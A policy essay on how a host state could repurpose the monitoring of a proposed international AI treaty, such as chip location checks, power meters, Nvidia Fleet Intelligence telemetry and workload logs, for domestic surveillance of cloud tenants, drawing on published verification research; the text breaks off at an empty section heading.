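# Host-government capture of AI treaty monitoring for domestic surveillance

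## What an AI treaty would monitor and how the data passes through the host state

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence, much as earlier treaties limited nuclear and chemical weapons. States that distrust one another would join such an agreement only if each could check on the rest. Most of the proposed checks, such as sensors in data centers, registers of chips and visits by foreign inspectors, take place inside the country being inspected, called the host state. The verifier is the international body or foreign government that does the checking. Host-government capture occurs when the host state uses the treaty's equipment, data or powers for something other than compliance, for instance to learn which opposition group has rented a server. No AI treaty of this kind is in force, so nobody has observed capture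 of one, but the published designs are detailed enough to show where it could happen.

Nearly all of them start from hardware. To train an AI system, a program adjusts billions of numerical settings over and over until the system's output improves, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, and the total FLOP of a training run is the usual measure of its size. Specialized processors, AI chips, do this work; the common yardstick is Nvidia's H100. Engineers join chips by fast links into a cluster, so that thousands of them can share one job, and the cluster stands in a data center, a building that supplies it with power and cooling. Simple multiplication connects these quantities:

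total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen thousand would need about a day and a half. A verifier who knows how many chips a country has and how long they ran can therefore set an upper limit on what the country could have trained.

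Software is harder to monitor than chips because anyone can copy it in secret at almost no cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds its draft treaty around chips because they are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that few companies make the chips, so a monitor can track them from the factory, whereas a hidden data center may escape detection and several small ones may train a model together. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a limit on computation becomes less effective over time. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research.

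### What the proposals would watch

That draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task could cause human extinction. It goes further than the other proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a ceiling (for example, 10²⁴ FLOP), approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep more than about sixteen H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition would first have to find the chips already sold, a task Scher and colleagues give to intelligence agencies and domestic police. They would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, inspections prompted by suspicion, and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing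 physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that could replace some of the visits.

To check compliance with the ban on certain research, states would also gather intelligence on researchers and interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for a security service to follow individually.

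Scher and Thiergart list possible monitoring methods rather than proposing a treaty. To locate chips, inspectors could count them and install cameras, or the chips could send signed replies to servers around the world, with the delay showing roughly how far away each chip is. To show that a data center is not training a large model, the company that runs it could keep a register of what every chip did. The verifier would re-run a sample of the registered jobs in a facility that both sides trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder method would limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The group could still answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to a training run spread over many groups, and nobody would have to see any code. Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart stress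 that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely more on inspectors, cameras and access to sites than one signed in ten years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, 2025) sorts the options for verifying compliance into six layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, either taps on the network between chips or analog sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and a combination would make up for the faults of any one layer. This redundancy helps the verifier, but it also gives somebody more chances to divert monitoring data, meaning everything that the treaty's devices, registers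 and inspections record, because there are more streams of it.

Akash Wasil and colleagues published a similar survey earlier, in 2024, which sorted verification methods by how much cooperation each needs from the state under suspicion. Scher and colleagues' account of chip monitoring also draws on a 2025 study by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

The difference between the proposals that matters most for capture is how much computing they would monitor. Baker and colleagues would cover only uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. MIRI's threshold of sixteen chips would cover many university laboratories and small firms. Even the higher threshold protects privacy less than it seems to, because small customers rent parts of large clusters, and a meter on the cluster measures their jobs too.

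### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No government has signed anything resembling these drafts. In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". China's commerce ministry counts a session held during trade talks that September as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the second in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the two delegations met that day is unconfirmed.

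The agenda was modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up the alert channel. Bessent also said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

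Even an alert channel would start with a domestic collection system. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Under that design, a company's report would go to its own government first, and only some reports would be shared with the other government.

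Export controls have gone further than diplomacy. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to such chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* describes the target as Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. Enforcing these controls requires knowing where the chips are and who is renting them, and a treaty's monitors would need the same information. One government imposes an export control and expects companies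 abroad to comply, but under a treaty the state hosting the chips would have agreed to collect much of this information.

### The path of one reading

Suppose a treaty is in force and a data center in the host state has a power meter on every row of servers. This hypothetical arrangement combines parts of several proposals. At three in the morning, the meter on one row records a jump from 200 to 600 kilowatts that lasts six hours.

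The meter signs the reading with a secret key, so that the verifier can tell later whether anyone has altered it. This signed statement, called an attestation, guards only against forgery. Anyone who obtains the reading can still read it unless the meter has also encrypted it for the verifier alone. The host state can also arrange access to the data before the meter takes its first reading. Its customs officers can open the meter on arrival, its engineers can clamp a second meter to the same cable, and a supplier under its jurisdiction can keep a copy of the key. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet such devices extensively and to constrain what they can do. Vetting by both states protects each from the other, but it protects a customer less well, since both states may accept a meter that the host can read.

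The reading next reaches the operator. Even if it only crosses the operator's network in encrypted form, the operator has its own records of that night, which show what job ran on the row, whose account paid for it and what address the customer logged in from. Those records link the jump in power to a named customer's six-hour job. A host state looking for names can therefore learn more from the operator than from the meter.

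The operator sends the reading, or perhaps a daily total, to the national authority, the host state's agency for collecting declarations and dealing with the verifier. The authority is the first place where the readings of every operator in the country are held together. An official there can pass a copy to the tax office or the security service. The verifier will see no sign of this, because the version sent abroad is still complete and correct, without the discrepancies that tampering might leave.

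The verifier compares the power used with the jobs declared and sends questions about any mismatch back through the national authority to the operator. Even a reasonable question, such as what ran on one row of servers on one night, gives the authority an internationally approved reason to demand from the operator the records of the customer whose job ran there. Capture can therefore begin without any dishonesty or error by the verifier.

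In some designs, such as the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, chips send their location replies straight to servers abroad, so no host agency needs to handle them. The replies still travel over cables in the host's territory, so the host could block them or record when each chip sends one. Under MIRI's plan for finding existing chips, by contrast, domestic police and intelligence agencies collect much of the data themselves, so the host state does not need to intercept it.

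### Four forms of capture

A host state could misuse this arrangement in four ways, and each needs a different defense. The simplest is to read the data, either from a second meter on the cable or from the national authority's files. Encryption and devices that report only a yes or a no both help a good deal against this.

A state that cannot read the data may still be able to obtain it by ordering whoever holds the readings or the key to hand them over. Even the strongest encryption does not prevent this if the operator has the key and its directors live in the host state. Protection then depends on custody, meaning who has physical and legal control over the data and the keys, and in which country.

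Repurposing the equipment takes more effort. With different software, a camera installed to count chips can recognize the technicians who walk past it. A network tap that compares traffic with a declared job could search the same traffic for particular words, if it has access to the content. A government can make such changes openly, by announcing them as measures against fraud or terrorism and passing a regulation to authorize them. Limits on what the hardware can physically record would be harder to get around than limits in its software. A rule that both states must approve every update would at least make the change visible to the other state.

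Finally, officials can use treaty powers selectively even if every reading stays sealed. If the national authority had to approve mid-sized training runs, it could approve a loyal firm's application in a week and delay a critical newspaper's for a year. It could inspect one company every month and never inspect its rival. Cryptography cannot prevent this, so the remedies come from administrative law: published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. For tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it, Baker and colleagues also propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

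### The third party

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules. They suggest reading their work as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would check on each other. In this two-party framing, the danger is a well-resourced state that cheats. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality chiefly as keeping models, data and code from thieves. A company's secrets therefore count, in effect, as its government's secrets.

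Users and firms are better understood as a third party whose interests conflict with those of both the verifier and the host state. A cloud company does not want a foreign inspector or its own government to study its customers' business. A human rights group that runs a language model on rented chips may have little to fear from the foreign verifier but much to fear from the host state. Who agrees with whom also depends on the issue. The host and the operator both want to hide the design of a valuable model from the verifier, while the verifier and the employee both want the employee to be able to report a violation without going to prison. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect such whistleblowers from state suppression, but it is harder to name a powerful ally for ordinary customers.

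Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power, and Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance using AI among the dangers that might justify slowing the technology down. But the two-party picture affects what counts as a benefit. Scher and Thiergart note, as a convenience, that many of their mechanisms would also serve to check compliance with domestic regulations. This is convenient for a government with sound safety rules to enforce, but a customer with reason to fear that government would see it as the risk itself, because the equipment would need little or no alteration to serve domestic purposes.

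A verifier has little reason to look for capture, or to complain about it, unless the treaty makes capture a violation in its own right. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be the host at home and the verifier abroad. Neither would lose any security if the other read the data of its own citizens, because doing so doesn't involve training a forbidden model. A government that objected would also invite questions about its own conduct.

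## What chip location checks reveal about chip owners and users

Location checks seem to be among the milder kinds of monitoring because they record where a chip is and nothing about the work it does. As recently as 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* noted that nobody could tell where an exported AI chip was or who owned it. One remedy is to time the chip's signed replies, which places it within tens or hundreds of kilometers. Another is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that Nvidia has begun to require some foreign customers to run. It records which chip it is, which server contains it and which network the server uses, so a host state would learn far more from it than from reply times about who owns or rents the chip.

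### How a reply time becomes a distance

A phone works out its position from satellite signals, but those seldom reach the inside of a data center, and an owner can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Computer scientists had already tried timing replies instead, to check whether cloud companies had quietly moved their customers' data abroad. Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is close. The check has five steps:

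1. A server in a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The key shows which chip replied, and the fresh number rules out a recording.
3. The landmark measures the round-trip time, from sending the number to receiving the reply, on its own clock.
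4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the exchange, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The formula for the fourth step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Suppose the reply takes 4 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 400 km. If a second landmark, 700 km from the first, also gets its reply in 4 milliseconds over fiber, the chip must be where the circles of 400 km radius around the landmarks overlap, an area about 100 km wide and 390 km long.

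No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, even over a radio or satellite link. But ordinary internet traffic takes detours, and Brass and Aarne estimate that a location check based on that speed might fail to confirm that a nearby chip is nearby in more than half of cases. In their example, which uses real internet delays, a message from Tokyo takes about 4.7 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so a chip in Tokyo is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't be in China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message takes about 24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km. Shanghai, Tokyo and many other places are within that distance, so the result gives an investigator a reason to look further but doesn't show where the chip is.

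*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever runs the machine can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than its physical limit. Cheating can therefore mostly just enlarge the area where a chip could be. For example, a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad could reply slowly so that this area included Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away.

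Many schemes use tighter distance estimates than the physical limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's report and shares its title, proposes that landmarks time messages to one another over known distances. For each delay, the landmarks would then use a distance that about 95% of the measurements fall within. This makes the circles smaller, but a private fiber line faster than the ordinary internet can then make a chip seem closer than it is.

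### What the timing method gives a host state

The precision of a location check depends on how many landmarks it uses and how close they are to the chip. Brass and Aarne give a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. According to the unsigned outline, researchers have reached about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and about the same in the United States with 450. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports 79 km for a chip near a dense group of landmarks and 298 km for one whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away. A verifier would probably need several landmarks in the same city to confirm that a chip is in a particular data center.

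Chip location checks are inexpensive by the industry's standards. Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough to enforce export controls, for less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 new servers near major data centers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing servers would cut the cost, and a demonstration on H100 chips used ones that Google already rents out. Estimates of the time needed also differ. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years, while *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes the method among those that could be ready in about one year.

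A host state would learn little from the measured locations, because it already knows from building permits and grid connections where the large data centers on its territory are. It may learn more from the network traffic that the checks create. Each chip must contact the landmarks repeatedly, since the unsigned outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone. Encryption hides the content of these messages, but an internet provider can still see which addresses send them. A government that collected these traffic records for a few weeks could list the addresses where controlled chips are running, including a few chips in a university basement or a newspaper's office, and note when each address stopped sending messages. No government is known to have done this, since no such network is in operation.

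Landmarks inside the host state would make the location estimate more precise, but they would also be within reach of the state's agents. Brass and Aarne worry that the Chinese military could seize landmarks in China and falsify their timings. They cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Access to the landmarks could also expose the chips' internet addresses, because in the unsigned outline each landmark that makes first contact with a chip passes the chip's address to the others.

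### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a maintenance tool. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to monitor the condition of the machine and its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. An Nvidia technical post says the agent regularly and automatically sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator views its machines on an Nvidia website and can group them by physical or cloud location. The agent's code is public, and Nvidia says the agent reads data without changing anything on the machine.

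Nvidia announced in a press release on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they were outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, including those of operators who had installed it for maintenance. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the method it would use to establish location.

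Commercial pressure had begun earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report from the same month, said that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In about a year, software that operators had installed to spot overheating chips became a condition of official partnership. This is an observed case of repurposing, although the pressure came from the exporting country, not a host state.

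Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists everything the agent collects and why. The table gives the fields most useful for identification, with Nvidia's reasons in the middle column. The last column is an inference about how a host state could use each field. No government is known to have used them this way.

| Field | Nvidia's stated purpose | What a host state could link it to |
|---|---|---|
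| GPU serial number | Warranty, returns and inventory | The buyer, if an invoice or import record lists the number |
| Machine UUID (a long identifying number that survives restarts) | Tracking a machine over its life | The same machine after the operator renames it or changes its address |
| Hostname (the machine's name on its network) | Finding the machine in logs | A firm, site or project, if the operator uses such names |
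| Public IP address | Tracing and auditing access from outside | The internet provider, its subscriber and often an approximate site |
| Private IP address | Grouping machines on one internal network | Other machines in the same cluster |
| MAC address (the network card's identifier) | Mapping the network and inventory | Entries in the operator's own network logs |
| Boot time | Measuring uptime and spotting frequent restarts | A power cut, a repair or a change of customer at a known hour |

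Each field reveals only a little, and some can mislead. For example, a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) may have a made-up network identifier. But the fields arrive together, so an official can combine them with other records. An official who finds a serial number on an import record could look it up in the Fleet Intelligence data, find the machine's public internet address, and ask the internet provider whose address it is. That would identify a company, and probably a building, without measuring any network delay.

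The list has no field for coordinates or customer names. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. It also reports that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from network delays, so an audit may include both timing and machine records.

The data goes to Nvidia, the operator can view its own part of it, and BIS relies on it in an audit. A host government such as Malaysia's does not receive the data, but the operator can download reports on its machines from Nvidia's website, and a host state with authority over the operator could demand a copy. The US government could get data on American data centers more simply, because Nvidia is an American company and holds records from many operators.

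### Country, site, machine, tenant

Location records differ in how closely they identify a chip and its user. They form a rough ladder:

| Rung | What the record shows | Usual source | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The chip is in a permitted country | Landmarks, even distant ones | An export control agency |
| Site | The chip is in the declared data center | Nearby landmarks or an inspector | A treaty verifier counting chips at declared sites |
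| Machine | Which chip it is and which server holds it | A signing key or serial number | A verifier that must not count one chip twice |
| Tenant | Which customer is renting the machine | The operator's customer records | An agency enforcing rules on customers |

Most treaties modeled on the published drafts would need location checks that identify the site and, to some extent, the machine. If a treaty forbids anyone to keep more than sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, the verifier has to know which facility each chip is in. It also has to tell chips apart, since otherwise one chip could respond to checks on a hundred missing ones. But the verifier could count chips without the serial numbers on their invoices, by using numbers that only it can link to particular chips. Those numbers would be of little use to an official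 trying to trace chips through import records.

A timing check may locate a chip only to the nearest country, but the signature identifies exactly which chip replied. Over months, even coarse positions form a history of each chip, showing when it moved or stopped replying.

Newer work would make a chip's identity harder to change. A person with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and let another machine answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose recognizing a chip by its hardware characteristics, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. An engineer can issue a new key, but a working fingerprint would stay with the chip after resale. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also works on rented machines that give the customer no access to built-in attestation. A government agency could presumably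 take such fingerprints by renting the machines.

Dissidents and small companies are most exposed when checks identify the customers who rent chips, and a rule about where chips may be located does not require that information. Enforcing a treaty that limits training does require knowing who is responsible for a very large run, but this applies only to the few developers who have to declare such runs, not to the thousands of customers who rent a handful of chips.

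### From the chip to the person using it

Location checks don't show who owns or uses a chip. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects to location tracking because a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American firm or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. By the unsigned outline's own account, its method can't catch someone who remotely uses chips located in a permitted country.

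The operator's records link a located chip to its user, as they did for the power meter's reading. One record shows which account had the machine at a given hour, and the customer's identity file names the account holder. Much of this information already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies record chip-hours and hardware configurations for billing, and classes such records as usable for monitoring now. A host state that has located a chip can therefore learn who was using it with one more request to the operator.

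Avellar and Grunewald distinguish location checks from checks on the user and on the use. They rate the timing method "not invasive" and an audit of how much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer "relatively invasive". Their scale measures how much access an auditor needs, not how much privacy a customer loses. They also rate identity checks on customers "not invasive", although those checks collect the information that a timing check leaves out.

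Anyone who owns chips and uses them on the premises, such as a laboratory or newsroom with its own server, may be identifiable from the address alone. Renting from a large cloud company gives users more cover against a location check, because many customers share the building, but less against a government order for the company to identify them.

Governments enforcing export controls have started to demand the missing information about users. Nvidia has said it will apply the US remote-access rules of November 2026 worldwide. Distance measurements cannot enforce such rules, so the operator has to know its customers.

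### Registries of chip owners

A registry would supply the owner's name even without the operator's help. Brass and Aarne describe one that might list each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, the country or place where it is in use, and other details. This would make cheating harder, because a smuggler trying to pass off a chip as one in a neighboring country would have to choose one that the registry already listed nearby. Under the unsigned outline, each chip's digital identity would be linked to its ownership history, and owners would have to report resales and retirements.

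Brass and Aarne compare location checks to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. A network refuses any phone whose unique number is on the list of stolen ones, so every phone has to transmit its number, stolen or not. A chip registry would likewise list mostly lawful owners, and a treaty would probably leave the host state's national authority to collect their declarations.

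The United States already has parts of such a registry. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS holds the quantities and end users named in export licence applications and shipping declarations. These records show what exporters have shipped, but not what is in a building today. Foreign data centers that the United States has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The records are weakest after resale, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. A treaty registry would have to track chips through those resales, so it would hold more names than BIS has now.

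### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The best-known attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in May 2025. According to Hoefer, it would require the Commerce Department to create a location-tracking system for export-controlled chips and require chipmakers to report suspected diversions. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-written by a company that sells location checks, describes a looser duty. The department would issue standards for "chip security mechanisms", and exporters might meet them with periodic physical inspections instead of location checks. The bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House when that paper appeared.

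There is no sign that Congress has enacted it. In early December 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* still described tracking devices in chips as something lawmakers had proposed and Nvidia had resisted. Nvidia had said that it doesn't put "secret tracking devices" in its products. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement because operators install it knowingly, though foreign cloud companies that want Nvidia's chips will soon have little choice but to install it.

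Hoefer objects that a tracking system would become a target. He argues that chips that report their location could be manipulated, and that the collected data could reveal sensitive sites to the adversaries the bill is meant to keep out. He also says that users could easily send location messages through proxies, servers that relay traffic. This last objection only partly holds against the timing method, because a relay adds delay. A relay can hide a chip's position, but it can't make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is.

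CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the timing method protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance". Brass and Aarne similarly claimed in 2024 that owners would prove roughly where their chips were, and that nobody could monitor them invasively without their cooperation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that location evidence can also help customers check that a cloud company processes their data in the country the law requires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could determine its own location and restrict itself in a forbidden area. This might avoid the need for a central file of positions, but it would also create a means of switching chips off.

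These replies are convincing for a list showing only that certain numbered chips are in certain countries, which would be of little use to a thief or a secret policeman. They are much weaker once a registry adds the owner's name or a program like Fleet Intelligence adds the network address. Brass and Aarne recommend such a registry to make the timing method reliable. The replies also leave open what oversight would prevent misuse against civil liberties. The assurance about cooperation assumes that an owner can refuse, but under a treaty, refusal would itself look like a violation.

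Hoefer would instead have Congress drop hardware tracking in favor of stricter customer vetting and closer monitoring of cloud systems, including who acquires the chips and how they use them. That might catch more smugglers, but it would also expose users by monitoring cloud tenants directly.

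## What power meters, network taps and workload logs reveal

Location checks can't show whether anyone is breaking a limit on training, so the proposals would add power meters, readings from the chips themselves, and taps on network cables. Meter and chip readings record how a job ran but contain no names or files. A host state with recordings of known jobs could still learn a lot about an unknown job by comparing them.

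Most of the compliance questions depend on distinguishing training from other work. Training repeats three steps: the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), the chip calculates how each of the model's settings should change (the backward pass), and the chip changes them (the optimizer update). Serving users with a finished model takes only the forward pass. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the finished model on it.

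### Power

Power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, even when a verifier compares them with the declared jobs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that, in the worst case, a meter on an Nvidia A100 chip could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. One reason is that the energy used per operation varied about 25-fold in their experiments, mostly with the number format, so many different jobs could use the same total energy.

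A host state interested in a tenant seldom needs an exact count, and the time and rough size of a job may be enough. For example, if each H100 chip accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the row of servers whose power use jumped from 200 to 600 kilowatts for six hours was running about 300 more chips. At half speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP during the job. That is less than a third of the threshold for monitoring training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, but a meter installed under the treaty would still have recorded the job.

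A faster sensor on a single chip also reveals the type of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models, each during both training and serving, and 25 activities unrelated to AI. A program that had learned from some of the models sorted recordings of the others into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip spends much of its time waiting for its memory and its power use drops briefly. The program did nearly as well with about 39,000 samples a second.

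Those results come from one chip. A meter on a row measures the combined power use of hundreds of chips, perhaps rented by several tenants, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether the patterns are still detectable in the combined reading. Very large jobs may remain recognizable. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites measurements across Microsoft's data centers in which training and serving had systematically different power patterns. An observer closer to the chip can learn more than the type of work. Kimpson and colleagues cite laboratory studies that recovered a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, from the magnetic field around a GPU. That would expose a developer's trade secret but not who was using the model.

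### Readings from inside the chip

Chips also produce telemetry, regular automatic readings of their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

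Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists equivalents of all nine among the readings that Fleet Intelligence gathers, along with the identifying fields already described. Anyone with that data could probably build a similar program if the samples came often enough. Several of the readings would separate training from serving even more directly.

Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that multiply large grids of numbers, and Fleet Intelligence records the share of time they are busy. Training tends to keep them busy in long, regular stretches. A chatbot writing one word at a time spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the GPU's memory is busy while its tensor cores do less. Separate counters cover different number formats. Heavy integer work suggests a model compressed for serving, and double-precision work suggests a scientific simulation.

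Memory use helps distinguish training a model from serving it, because training has more to store. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes to serve, at two bytes per parameter. Training it by a common method takes about 112 gigabytes, because the chips must also hold the planned change to each parameter and running averages of earlier changes.

Training and serving also produce different traffic between chips. When many chips train one model, they must combine their results at every step, which sends regular bursts of data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Traffic from serving follows users' requests, and usually far less of it passes between groups of chips. This difference makes Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on data flow workable.

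Energy is the reading that Nvidia itself links to customers. Its documentation says a running total helps operators understand "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". Operators can match the total with their rental records for billing and planning. A ministry that favored one AI company could use the same figures to see when a rival began a large training run and roughly how much it was spending.

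Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because the readings include no code, training data or model settings. But a program trained on different examples can use similar data to answer different questions. They cite one study that used chip counters to find covert cryptocurrency mining, and a host state that bans mining would have an obvious reason to use a treaty's telemetry the same way. Another study they cite distinguished families of serving jobs with 87 to 93% accuracy, though its more detailed counters made the jobs take at least 13 times as long.

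The same equipment may work better for watching a country's own firms than for catching its government cheating, because ordinary tenants have no reason to disguise their jobs. Disguised training lowered the detection rate in both sets of experiments, and Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. For ordinary tenants, the relevant figure is the high accuracy on undisguised work.

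False alarms also affect tenants. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly labeled about 3% of the non-training samples as training. At that rate, checking 10,000 innocent jobs once each would flag about 300, and every flag could give the national authority grounds to ask the operator for a tenant's records. Rahman and Tajdari expect a stricter regulator to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs, which would give it more of these grounds.

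### Workload logs and reports

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving cloud companies this sorting job before anyone had tested it so thoroughly. The paper calls the task workload classification, which means deciding whether a customer's job belongs to a category that a rule covers, such as training a very large model. A related task, compute accounting, estimates how many operations the job used. When the paper appeared, a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

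Heim and colleagues judged both feasible for large jobs, mostly with records the companies already kept. These include billing records of chip-hours, which customers can hardly falsify. Companies also record power use and traffic between servers to keep their services running, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, they usually can't inspect a customer's code and data, so checking what a model was trained on would have required new technology.

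The paper excludes customers' data from examination but adds in a footnote that some metadata could still expose details of that data. It also notes that cloud companies share their records when a government makes an enforceable request. If a log already linked chip readings to an account number, a host state would not have to match them itself, and an official could ask for every customer whose jobs the company had classified as training.

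Chips could instead report conclusions without the readings behind them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues describe verifiable reports of selected facts about a job, such as the amount of computation, the training technique or the data used. A report that a run stayed below the treaty's limit would reveal much less than a second-by-second log. A report on the training data could reveal more, for example that a newspaper was training a model on leaked documents. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

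### Taps between chips

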